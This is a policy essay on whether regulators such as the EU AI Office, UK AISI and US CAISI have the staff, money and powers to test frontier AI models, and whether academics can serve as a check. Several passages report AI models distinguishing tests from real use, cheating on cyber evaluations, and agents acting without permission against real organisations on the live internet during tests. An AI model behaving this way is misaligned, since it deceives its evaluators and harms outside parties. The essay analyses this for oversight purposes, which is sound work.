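# Can regulators oversee AI models with the resources they have, and can academic researchers act as a check?

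## Who checks AI models, and the argument for involving academics

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of data to do many kinds of work, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, distinguishes the model from the system people use. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies do it.

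AI models can help people commit fraud or mount cyberattacks, and they sometimes act in ways nobody intended. Governments have therefore begun to supervise the companies that build them, which depends on someone testing the models. The companies do much of that testing themselves. Government institutes, private evaluators and university researchers also test models, and people disagree about how much each should do.

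### Models, providers and evaluations

Many of the relevant legal terms come from the EU's AI Act of 2024. *General-purpose AI models*, a page by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be integrated into many other products. The Bundesnetzagentur describes a provider under the Act as anyone who develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market, whether for payment or free of charge. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are providers. Some models carry what the Act calls systemic risk, such as a threat to public security. Their providers have extra duties, including model evaluation and risk assessment, according to Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026).

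An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Red-teaming involves testers trying to make the model misbehave. Human uplift testing measures how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. The provider runs a first-party evaluation, while a tester who neither built nor sells the model runs a third-party one.

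### Why one model can get very different scores

A model's score can depend heavily on elicitation, which is the prompts, tools, settings and computing time a tester uses to bring out the model's full ability. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark made of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports a best score of 62.7% in the standard set-up, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The same model's best score was 99.9% in an adapted set-up that preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. At the "low" reasoning setting, it scored 17.5% in the standard set-up and 98.0% in the adapted one, and the lower score cost more, about $38,000 against $21,000. By 17 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed the next version, GPT-6.2, at 100%.

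Both of Astra's scores are valid. ARC Prize uses the standard set-up to compare models under identical conditions, and the adapted one to see how well a model does with the features its provider designed for it. Someone worried about misuse probably cares more about the higher score, since a capable attacker will use whatever works best.

Scores on some tests also depend on how much computing the model is allowed to use. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) than published tests usually allow. On a dozen hard mathematics problems from FrontierMath, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, going from 64,000 to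 5 million tokens added 11.9 points, but some of that gain came from telling the model whether each answer was right. Without this feedback, the gain was 8.3 points. Scores on a medical benchmark and one of the two software benchmarks rose by only about 0.3 points. The gains varied widely between models. Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, so a tester who keeps using an old, small budget may underestimate each new generation by more than the last.

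Small testing bodies have a particular reason to worry about this. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a controlled comparison of the software that testers wrap around a model, reports that evaluators who pick a poor wrapper measure less ability and pay more for each unit of it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on what models can do, argues that a capability claim "is really just a claim about a testing configuration" if it leaves out the elicitation, meaning how testers drew out the model's abilities.

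Underestimating a model's abilities is usually the worse error for safety, because a weak test makes a hazardous model look harmless. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. They also describe an "evaluation gap" in which good test scores overstate how useful a system is in practice, because tests leave out much of the complexity of real work.

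### Confirming a result, finding a hazard, judging compliance

"Checking a model" can mean any of three jobs, and they call for different people.

A checker may want to confirm a result that the provider has published. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this verification, which means establishing whether a specific claim is true. The checker needs the same version of the model, the same questions and the same elicitation. Anyone who tried to reproduce Astra's 99.9% with the standard set-up would score more than 37 points lower and might wrongly conclude that the figure was false.

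Finding a hazard that the provider did not report is a much more open-ended task than reproducing a published score, because testers have no number to compare against and must decide what to look for. The provider may have missed the hazard, never looked for it, or kept quiet about it. Brundage and colleagues draw a lesson from penetration testing, in which specialists attack a computer system by searching for unexpected weaknesses and combining small ones, which a checklist would miss. Testers with different backgrounds will try different things, so extra people add more to this search than to the reproduction of a single score. If they find nothing, that is only weak evidence that no hazard exists.

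Another question is whether the provider met a legal duty, such as the requirement in Article 55 of the AI Act that providers of models with systemic risk carry out adversarial testing. The provider's records may settle this better than a fresh test would, because the duty concerns its conduct, and it can comply or break the rules whether or not its model is dangerous. Outsiders can supply evidence, but only a public authority can use it to issue an order or impose a fine.

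### What each kind of checker may demand

Regulators have legal power over providers. In the EU, Marcelin notes, only the AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office may evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access through the model's programming interface or by other means, including its source code. This power starts on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. The Office answers to the Commission, and the EU's Court of Justice can review its fines.

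State testing bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), answer to their governments but cannot compel a provider to do anything. AISI tests the models that companies choose to submit. Still, Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release tests by the two institutes found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

Commercial and nonprofit evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, get whatever access their agreements with providers allow, and the terms are usually confidential. They answer to their boards and to the clients or donors who pay them. Brundage and colleagues see a possible conflict of interest because evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

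Academic researchers cannot demand anything from AI developers. They answer to their universities, their funders and the colleagues who review their papers, and most have only the access an ordinary customer has. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), citing earlier research, reports that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing that access or facing legal threats. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University says many researchers do not report the flaws they find because they have no legal protection and no shared channel for reporting them. An academic whom the Commission appoints as an expert under Article 92 is in a different position, because the Commission can demand access for the evaluation.

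### What the rules require in twenty jurisdictions

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills provision by provision. The sample includes the EU, the UK, Japan, India, Brazil and South Korea, but not the United States or China, where companies build most of the strongest models. The figures therefore describe governments that mainly deal with providers from other countries.

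| Provisions on evaluation or verification, as of 30 July 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| All provisions, across sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions | 136 |
| In binding law | 6 |
| In binding law and addressed to the company that built the model | 2 |
| Recording self-assessment | 90 |
| Admitting an independent third party | 30 |

The last two rows overlap, since some rules offer a choice. The two binding duties on a model's builder are Article 55 of the EU Act and Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 framework act. The paper's abstract mentions only the EU duty, but the detailed count includes Korea's. Even the EU duty does not require a third party to take part. Many of the rules counted as "self-assessment" concern a bank or a government agency testing a system it bought, rather than a provider testing its own. Still, under most provisions, the party under scrutiny does the checking.

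Most of the rules also name a kind of test without saying what counts as passing it, so a regulator has little basis for deciding whether a company has done enough. Schwab and colleagues found that, of eleven jurisdictions with a government evaluation body, only the EU has one that can act on its findings.

The counts show how many rules a place has rather than how strong they are. New South Wales alone accounts for thirteen of Australia's 25 provisions. The counts also cover only what documents require, so they don't measure what companies do. A Japanese expert told the researchers that firms understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", whatever its legal form. Neither caveat much changes the main finding that rules often call for evaluation, seldom make it mandatory, and mostly leave it to the organisation with something to lose.

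### The argument in three premises

The case for involving academics starts from that arrangement. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Regulators lack the resources to test models adequately.
2. Nobody should accept providers' own results without verification.
3. Academics have relevant skill, numbers and independence.

Therefore, governments should design oversight so that academics can check models.

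Premise 1 would be false if a regulator could test every important model well enough to bring out its capabilities, and soon enough to act on the results. It would be much weaker if a regulator could order providers to do the testing or appoint experts to do it, because a small staff could then direct a great deal of work. Brundage and colleagues think most governments struggle to recruit and keep the necessary specialists, but staffing figures for particular regulators are a better test than this general judgement. The meaning of "adequately" also depends on the task, since a team large enough to read a provider's safety documents and judge compliance may be far too small to search for unknown hazards.

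Premise 2 would fail only if outsiders regularly reproduced providers' results and found no serious errors or omissions, which they seldom get the chance to do at present. Researchers writing for Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, observed that companies advertise safety based on internal red-teaming that neither governments nor independent researchers can validate. The AI Office's new powers weaken that point for one regulator. Brundage and colleagues give two reasons for distrust: developers cannot foresee everything that might go wrong, and commercial pressure to release discourages caution. Only the second raises a question of honesty. A scrupulous provider that fails to draw out its model's full capabilities will still publish a reassuring number. But providers know their models better than anyone else, and a check by outsiders with poor access may be worth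 less than the result it is meant to test.

Premise 3 makes three separate claims about academics: that they have the relevant skill, that there are many of them, and that they are independent. Any of these could be false even if the others are true. Academics would lack the relevant skill if they mostly tested outdated models, or tested current ones with weak elicitation. Their numbers would matter little if few had the resources to do the work. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) names three resources that an auditor needs, and a large computer science department does not guarantee any of them. Academics would not be independent if a provider could stop their research by closing an account.

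Even if all three premises hold, they don't establish that academics should do the checking. Regulators' limits and providers' conflicts of interest support some kind of outside check, but academics are only one candidate. Brundage and colleagues accept both points and propose private auditors working under government supervision. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, so they have some stake in the answer. To justify preferring academics, or adding them, one has to show that they do something that state institutes and hired auditors do worse or not at all. The search for unreported hazards looks like the best prospect, because variety among testers matters most there and academics don't need a client to approve the question. Academics have no special claim to the task of judging legal duties.

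A shortage of testers at regulators counts heavily against making them the only ones who examine AI models. It counts much less against having them make the final decision, using evidence from whoever has it. In financial auditing, private firms already examine the accounts, while public authorities set and enforce the rules. An academic who finds a flaw in a model cannot order the provider to repair or withdraw it. Someone with legal power has to read the finding, judge whether it is sound, and act, so a regulator that leaves most of the testing to others still needs staff who can tell a good test from a bad one.

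## Whether regulators have the staff, money and skill to test models

A testing body's capacity has five parts, and a body can be strong in one and weak in another. Staff means the people who can run tests, usually far fewer than the total headcount. Pay determines whether the body can hire people whom AI companies also want. The computing budget limits how long testers can let a model work on a task. Technical knowledge includes knowing how to build tests, draw out a model's full ability and notice when a score is wrong. Freedom from political direction means that ministers and presidential aides cannot choose what staff test or keep the results from the public. Money helps with the first four, though sometimes slowly, but does little to prevent political direction.

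The EU's AI Office, the UK's AISI and the US's CAISI differ on all five. CAISI has recently become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of the evidence about it predates the change and uses the older name.

### Staff and money

| | EU AI Office | UK AISI | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 140, about 40 of them in the AI safety unit (2026) | About 250, some 90 of them technical (August 2025) | Less than a third of AISI's number (July 2026) |
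| Money | €46.5 million (2025 figure) | Roughly $80–90 million a year (2026) | $10 million from Congress, about $15 million with a loan (fiscal year 2026) |
| Pay | $55,000–120,000, lightly taxed (2025 adverts) | Up to about $195,000 below senior leadership (May 2026) | About $195,000 at the top of the ordinary federal scale (2025) |

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave the AI Office's headcount in answer to a question from a member of the European Parliament. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports the answer as more than 140 staff, with "over 40" in the safety unit, most of whom have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. On 28 July 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit at 36. The two figures may describe different months, or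 only one may include support staff. "About 40" is a fair working number. Neither count separates the staff who test models from those who read documents, write guidance or talk to providers, and that split matters more than the gap between the two figures.

The Office has grown more slowly than it planned. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. If Virkkunen's figure is roughly right, its staff had grown by less than half that number by mid-2026.

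AISI's staff numbers seem to conflict more sharply. AISI said in August 2025 that it employed around 250 people, while The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, from May 2026, gives "roughly 100 employees". The lower number probably counts only technical staff, since it is close to the 90 that AISI reported. Otherwise, a well-funded institute would have lost more than half its staff in nine months, and nothing else suggests that it did.

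CAISI's two budget figures, $15 million and $10 million, differ because the larger one includes a temporary loan. According to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank that wants a larger CAISI, Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, and a government technology fund lent CAISI another $10 million, spread over two years at $5 million a year. CAISI can therefore spend $15 million this year, but would have $10 million a year after the loan runs out if Congress changed nothing.

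Comparisons of CAISI's funding with that of its UK counterpart, AISI, also differ because they use different figures for CAISI's budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, says CAISI gets about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July, says AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding. The first comparison starts from $10 million for CAISI and the second from $15 million, so both put AISI's budget between $80 million and $90 million a year. The often-quoted £360 million is the UK government's total backing for AISI, so it isn't comparable with one year of CAISI's funding.

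The Institute for Progress estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, CAISI's whole $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing.

### Providers' money, and where it matters

Testing a model takes far less computing than training one, so comparing CAISI's budget with the cost of developing a model is a poor way to judge whether CAISI can do its job. At its current rate of funding, CAISI would receive less in a decade than one leading AI system costs to develop. But *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists proposal for a larger CAISI, cites an estimate that a government evaluation cluster would need 128 to 512 advanced chips. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,000, and xAI's Colossus cluster has 200,000.

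Providers' wealth hurts testing bodies most directly by letting providers offer higher pay to the people both want to hire. Technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures a year, and a few have received packages worth hundreds of millions, according to Transformer. The AI Office's advertised salaries would be good for a university, but they go no higher than $120,000.

Yet pay does not explain the differences between the three bodies very well. AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000, about $195,000. That is almost exactly the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, but AISI built a team more than three times the size of CAISI's. Many of its researchers turned down multimillion-dollar offers to do what some described to The New York Times as a government "tour of duty". Some experts will evidently take a large pay cut if there is a post to fill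 and the work interests them.

Hiring rules seem to matter as well. Everyone at the AI Office must be an EU citizen, and there is informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Recruitment takes months, and Transformer heard that candidates had accepted other jobs while they waited. In autumn 2025 the safety unit had no head, and the Office still hadn't filled the post of lead scientific adviser, though applications had closed in December 2024. AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. At least two AI Office staff moved to AISI during 2025.

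### What the staff know

All three bodies have some experts. The AI Office hired Jan Brauner from Oxford and RAND, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. CAISI's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI. Transformer reports that the centre is widely believed to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

AISI has the best public record. Its staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, and its red team took about six hours to get hacking tips from the ChatGPT model that was newest in May 2026. OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. This is weak evidence about skill, since CAISI may have reported problems privately, but it suggests that a larger team finds more vulnerabilities,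 or at least has more of its findings published.

Even AISI's researchers do not learn how providers train and build their best models, The New York Times reports. They can see that a safeguard fails without knowing whether the provider recently changed the training data or skipped a step.

### Why a good test is expensive

Testers usually cap the tokens, time or money a model may use, to keep tests affordable and comparable. AISI explained in March 2026 that these caps used to make little difference to results. Older models lost track of long tasks and failed to recover from mistakes, so they usually still failed when given a bigger budget.

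That has changed for cyberattacks. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported results from a set of narrow hacking exercises. About 8% of the tasks went unsolved until models had a budget of at least 10 million tokens per task, and some needed 50 million. A longer simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

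AISI also estimated each model's "time horizon", the length of hacking task it can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For the strongest models, this was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. An official who saw only the first figure would greatly underestimate what the models can do.

Low token budgets also distort the trend. AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months, using a cap of 2.5 million tokens. Over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens.

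The finding comes mainly from hacking and software tasks, where a model can run its code and check whether it worked. Bigger budgets barely changed scores on a medical benchmark, so the cost of testing may be a serious problem for some risks and a minor one for others.

The cost of testing can be roughly estimated from AISI's analysis, which used 78 hacking tasks. Assuming a tester runs each task ten times and pays $5 per million tokens, testing one model would cost at most about $10,000 with the cap of 2.5 million tokens per run, or $195,000 with a cap of 50 million. At the higher cap, ten models would cost up to nearly $2 million. If three other risk areas were as expensive, the total would reach $7.8 million, more than half of CAISI's entire current budget. The actual cost would be lower, since a run stops when the model succeeds. For comparison, the Institute for Progress budgets for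 computing at 8% of staff and overhead costs, or about $5.7 million in its plan for an $84 million CAISI.

Staff are the larger cost. Testers have to try several set-ups to get a model's best performance, then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to learn whether it solved the problem, guessed, or failed because the question was faulty. They cannot skip the reading, because the model may have cheated. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

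Regulators also need skilled engineers to keep the models contained during testing. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Testers had run one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, and AISI found that in 10 of those runs an agent had acted without permission on the live internet, against real people and organisations. It catalogued 19 such actions. The team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. AISI is the best-funded of the three bodies, so a unit with a fraction of its engineers should expect to do worse at containing models.

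Some tests need the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and whoever holds them becomes a target for thieves. The Federation of American Scientists wants CAISI to have a facility cut off from outside networks and secure enough to withstand attacks by foreign states. The facility is the main item in the federation's plan that would take a long time to set up. The federation estimates total set-up costs for the plan at $155–275 million.

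### How many models could forty people test?

This example uses assumed numbers, not data about the AI Office. If 20 of a unit's 40 staff each spend 200 days a year testing, the unit has 4,000 person-days for tests. A thorough test needs 8 people for 30 days in each of 4 risk areas, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, which comes to 960 person-days per model. The unit could therefore test about four models a year.

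The number of models that can be tested in a year equals (testers × days each tester works) ÷ (areas tested × people per area × days per area). That number doubles if there are twice as many testers and halves if each area takes twice as long to test.

| Assumption | Person-days per model | Models a year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 960 | 4.2 |
| 36 staff, half of them testing | 960 | 3.8 |
| 40 staff, 30 of them testing | 960 | 6.3 |
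| 60 days per risk area | 1,920 | 2.1 |
| 10 days per risk area | 320 | 12.5 |
| 2 risk areas | 480 | 8.3 |
| 4 people, 10 days, 2 risk areas | 80 | 50 |

Whether the unit has 36 people or 40 is disputed, but the difference matters far less than the depth of the tests. The heaviest test in the table takes 24 times as much work per model as the lightest. A unit that re-runs a ready-made set of tasks can test every important model of the year, but if it wants to build new tests, try different set-ups and look for hazards nobody has described, it can test only a few.

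AISI has tested more models than the starting case implies. By the end of 2025, about two years after its creation, it had tested more than 30 advanced models, or around 15 a year. The formula would give about nine a year if half of AISI's 90 technical staff tested models, and AISI had far fewer people for much of that time. It must have spent much less than 960 person-days on the average model. Its published 2026 evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 each concern cyber ability, and the Mythos results came out six days after Anthropic announced the model. The starting case is therefore pessimistic for an experienced team repeating familiar tests, but more realistic for a new unit or for a model that can do something existing tests do not measure.

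The number of models that need testing is just as uncertain. Between April and November 2026, at least nine leading models were released or reached government testers: Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Fable, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. These come from five companies, and the list includes none from Google, Meta or xAI. The starting case covers fewer than half of the nine. Some are updates that a tester could examine more lightly, although a small update can remove a safeguard.

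Annual averages also don't show whether testers could finish each test in time. Twenty testers working on nothing else would need 48 working days to complete one thorough test. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 invites companies to give the US government access to a model for up to 30 days before wider release. That is about 22 working days, so testing the model in that time would take 44 testers. Several models can also need testing at once, as Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did in the weeks around April 2026.

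### Little relief from national authorities

Under the AI Act, national authorities in the EU's member states are responsible for supervising most AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, but not general-purpose models. Each country had to name its authorities and a single point of contact by 2 August 2025. Marcelin found that by March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for eight of the 27 countries. The count may exaggerate the delay, because a country could have chosen an authority before it appeared on the list, but it is still low for seven months after the deadline.

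Slow progress in the member states leaves fewer trained people elsewhere in the EU who could help the AI Office or report problems they see when models are used, though it doesn't directly reduce the number of models the Office can test. The Office may also get more work. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would make the Office the sole supervisor of AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and would have it supervise AI built into very large online platforms. EU lawmakers were still negotiating the text as of May 2026.

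### An order to stop publishing

In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. The pause was CAISI's worst difficulty that year and had little to do with its budget. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's report, which relied on unnamed sources. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials behind the pause, which was to last while the government carried out the executive order of 2 June. CAISI would go on testing models and sharing results inside the government.

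The order has a plausible security rationale, because a detailed account of how well a model breaks into computer networks could help attackers. The executive order also sets up a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability, run by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, according to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from Senator Ted Budd's office. Budd, a Republican, supports the security aim, but in his letter he asks the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", because other researchers and companies build on its findings.

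CAISI still published some assessments after the order. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that was not released until 16 June, after the order. In July, CAISI and AISI published a joint preliminary assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. Both reports cover foreign models, which suggests that the order mostly affected findings about American ones. CAISI's reporting on Chinese models also had gaps. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained in an August letter to the commerce secretary that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on censorship and propaganda. Khanna (2026) asked for an explanation by 1 September.

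Like the rules, CAISI's leadership kept changing. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over the agency. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director then became acting head, and CAISI still had no permanent head in November. In May, without giving a reason, the Commerce Department took down a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

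In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House to work under Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics cited by ABC News fear that officials could soften findings to please the industry. Others think the move could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money.

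The optimists have a point that CAISI could get more attention by moving closer to the people who make decisions. It seems to have tested one of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models only days before the administration restricted them, but Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision. Moving closer may badly damage CAISI's credibility, though. If the White House can hold back a report, readers can't tell whether CAISI found nothing wrong or found a problem and kept quiet, and a bigger budget for testing wouldn't resolve that doubt.

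AISI and the AI Office are not independent of politics either. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister, and the institute shares many of its results only with certain companies and government agencies. But it still regularly publishes evaluations, including unflattering ones about its own security. The AI Office is part of the Commission, whose political leaders decide how many staff it gets and also want good relations with AI companies and foreign governments. In October 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described criticism within Europe of the pace of enforcement and the resources given to it.

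### Is the shortage a choice?

A government could pay for a large team of testers if it wanted one. The UK built one in about two years without coming close to industry salaries. The Institute for Progress calculates that if the US spent the same share of its government budget on AI evaluation as the UK does, CAISI would get $850 million a year. A budget of $84 million for CAISI would be about the price of one F-35 fighter jet.

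This is a good objection to treating the shortage as unavoidable. The shortage exists today whatever its cause, so the objection doesn't make premise 1 false. But it weakens the argument for relying on academics, because if governments could fix the shortage cheaply, they might do better to hire testers than to ask universities to fill in.

Several proposals would enlarge these bodies:

| Body | Proposal | Size |
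|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Pour Demain's recommendation for supervising general-purpose models | At least 160 staff by 2030 |
| AI Office | Axel Voss, member of the European Parliament | At least 200 staff in the compliance and safety units |
| CAISI | President's budget request for 2027 | $27 million |
| CAISI | Institute for Progress, limited and full versions | $26 million or $84 million a year |
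| CAISI | "CAISI+", from the Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million a year and 80–150 technical staff |

With 160 staff, half of them testing, the illustrative unit could examine almost 17 models a year at 960 person-days each, enough for all nine models named above and several more. CAISI+ could examine between eight and sixteen if half of its technical staff tested. On paper, the larger plans would close most of the gap in routine testing. All of these estimates of need come from people campaigning for bigger budgets, but the estimates are believable because AISI's staff and spending are of similar size.

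Governments have so far moved towards the smaller figures. The $27 million request is close to the Institute for Progress's limited version, under which CAISI would run basic evaluations but leave many of its assigned tasks undone. In Congress, a spending ceiling limited a CAISI bill to $20 million. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock told Transformer that with that sum CAISI could do roughly what it does now "but maybe a little bit better". A draft bill offering $100 million had stalled by July. In Europe, AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks backed the target of 160 in an open letter, but the target is still only a request.

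Hiring would take years even if the money were available. To grow from 40 to 160 people by 2030, a single unit would have to add about 30 a year. The whole AI Office appears to have grown by only about 15 people between autumn 2025 and mid-2026. Looser citizenship rules and faster recruitment might help as much as higher salaries and would cost much less.

Testing each model will also take more work. AISI finds that the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises with the time a person would take to do it, following a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. An hour-long task uses millions of tokens, and a week-long one takes billions. If the length of task that models can handle kept doubling every 4.7 months for two more years, it would grow to about 34 times its current level, and a test at that limit would use 12 to 34 times as many tokens. Falling prices would offset some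 of the extra cost. AISI is also looking for ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

Tests become outdated as models improve. Two models solved one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations from start to finish within weeks of each other in spring 2026, and a test that the best models pass can no longer show which of them is more dangerous. The Institute for Progress expects evaluations to run for many years before they need major changes, which would free engineers for other work, but this looks optimistic. A unit of 160 would have to spend much of its time building harder tests.

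## Whether legal powers can make up for a small staff

The best reply to premise 1 is that a regulator could supervise AI models much as a tax authority supervises taxpayers. A tax authority audits only a small share of returns, but most people still declare their income, partly because the authority can demand their records and punish lies. An AI regulator could likewise leave most of the testing to providers, demand their records, examine a few models closely, and punish false statements heavily enough to make cheating unprofitable. A unit of about 40 people might then deter every provider from lying, even though it can't test every model thoroughly.

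The EU is the natural place to try this, since the AI Office can compel providers while AISI and CAISI cannot.

### From a request for documents to a fine

The AI Act gives the Commission a series of increasingly severe powers over providers of general-purpose models. The AI Office has been able to use these powers on the Commission's behalf since 2 August 2026, although providers generally have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the Act.

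Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires providers to draw up, and anything else it needs to judge compliance (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*). The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the Office, can ask the Commission to make such a request. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Office says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if these don't resolve its concerns.

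If the documents leave doubts, the Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for source code, the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the testers do, so that the provider doesn't learn their questions.

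A small office can also use outside experts to test models, choosing them from a standing list or directly from the Scientific Panel. The Commission must judge whether these experts are independent, taking into account any contracts they have had with providers over at least the previous 12 months. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which work under agreements with providers, may find it harder to show independence than academics without such contracts. But Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the leading models, so the Commission may struggle to find enough.

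The European Commission can then demand changes. Under *Article 93*, it may request that a provider comply with its basic duties, reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, as published on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The same limit applies whether the provider breaks the Act's main rules, refuses access to a model, or supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information".

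Christoph gives a lower maximum fine, 1% or €7.5 million, for failures to supply information or access, but this conflicts with the article's text. The difference matters because a provider would have good reason to lie to the regulator if the fine for lying were at most a third of the fine for the breach it concealed.

In urgent cases, the Commission doesn't have to take these steps in order. It can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. To do so, it needs initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage, for example to health. A fine takes longer because the Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply, and give the provider's outside lawyers and experts access to the file. A regulator that relies on penalties needs fewer testers, but it needs investigators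 and lawyers who can win a long court case against a very rich company.

### The first four months

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models, and filled the long-vacant post of lead scientific adviser.

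The August requests are good evidence for the reply to premise 1. A unit of 40 could run an estimated four thorough tests a year, so testing one model from each of 30 companies would take it more than seven years. The Office sent questions to all 30 within a month of gaining its powers, although reading the answers well takes much more work than sending the questions.

The harder cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke into outside organisations during tests in the summer. Foo (2026) reported on 31 July that, according to Commission officials, both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before the incidents became public. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the companies also handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The German news agency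 dpa-AFX published *KI-Angriffe* (2026) on 9 October.

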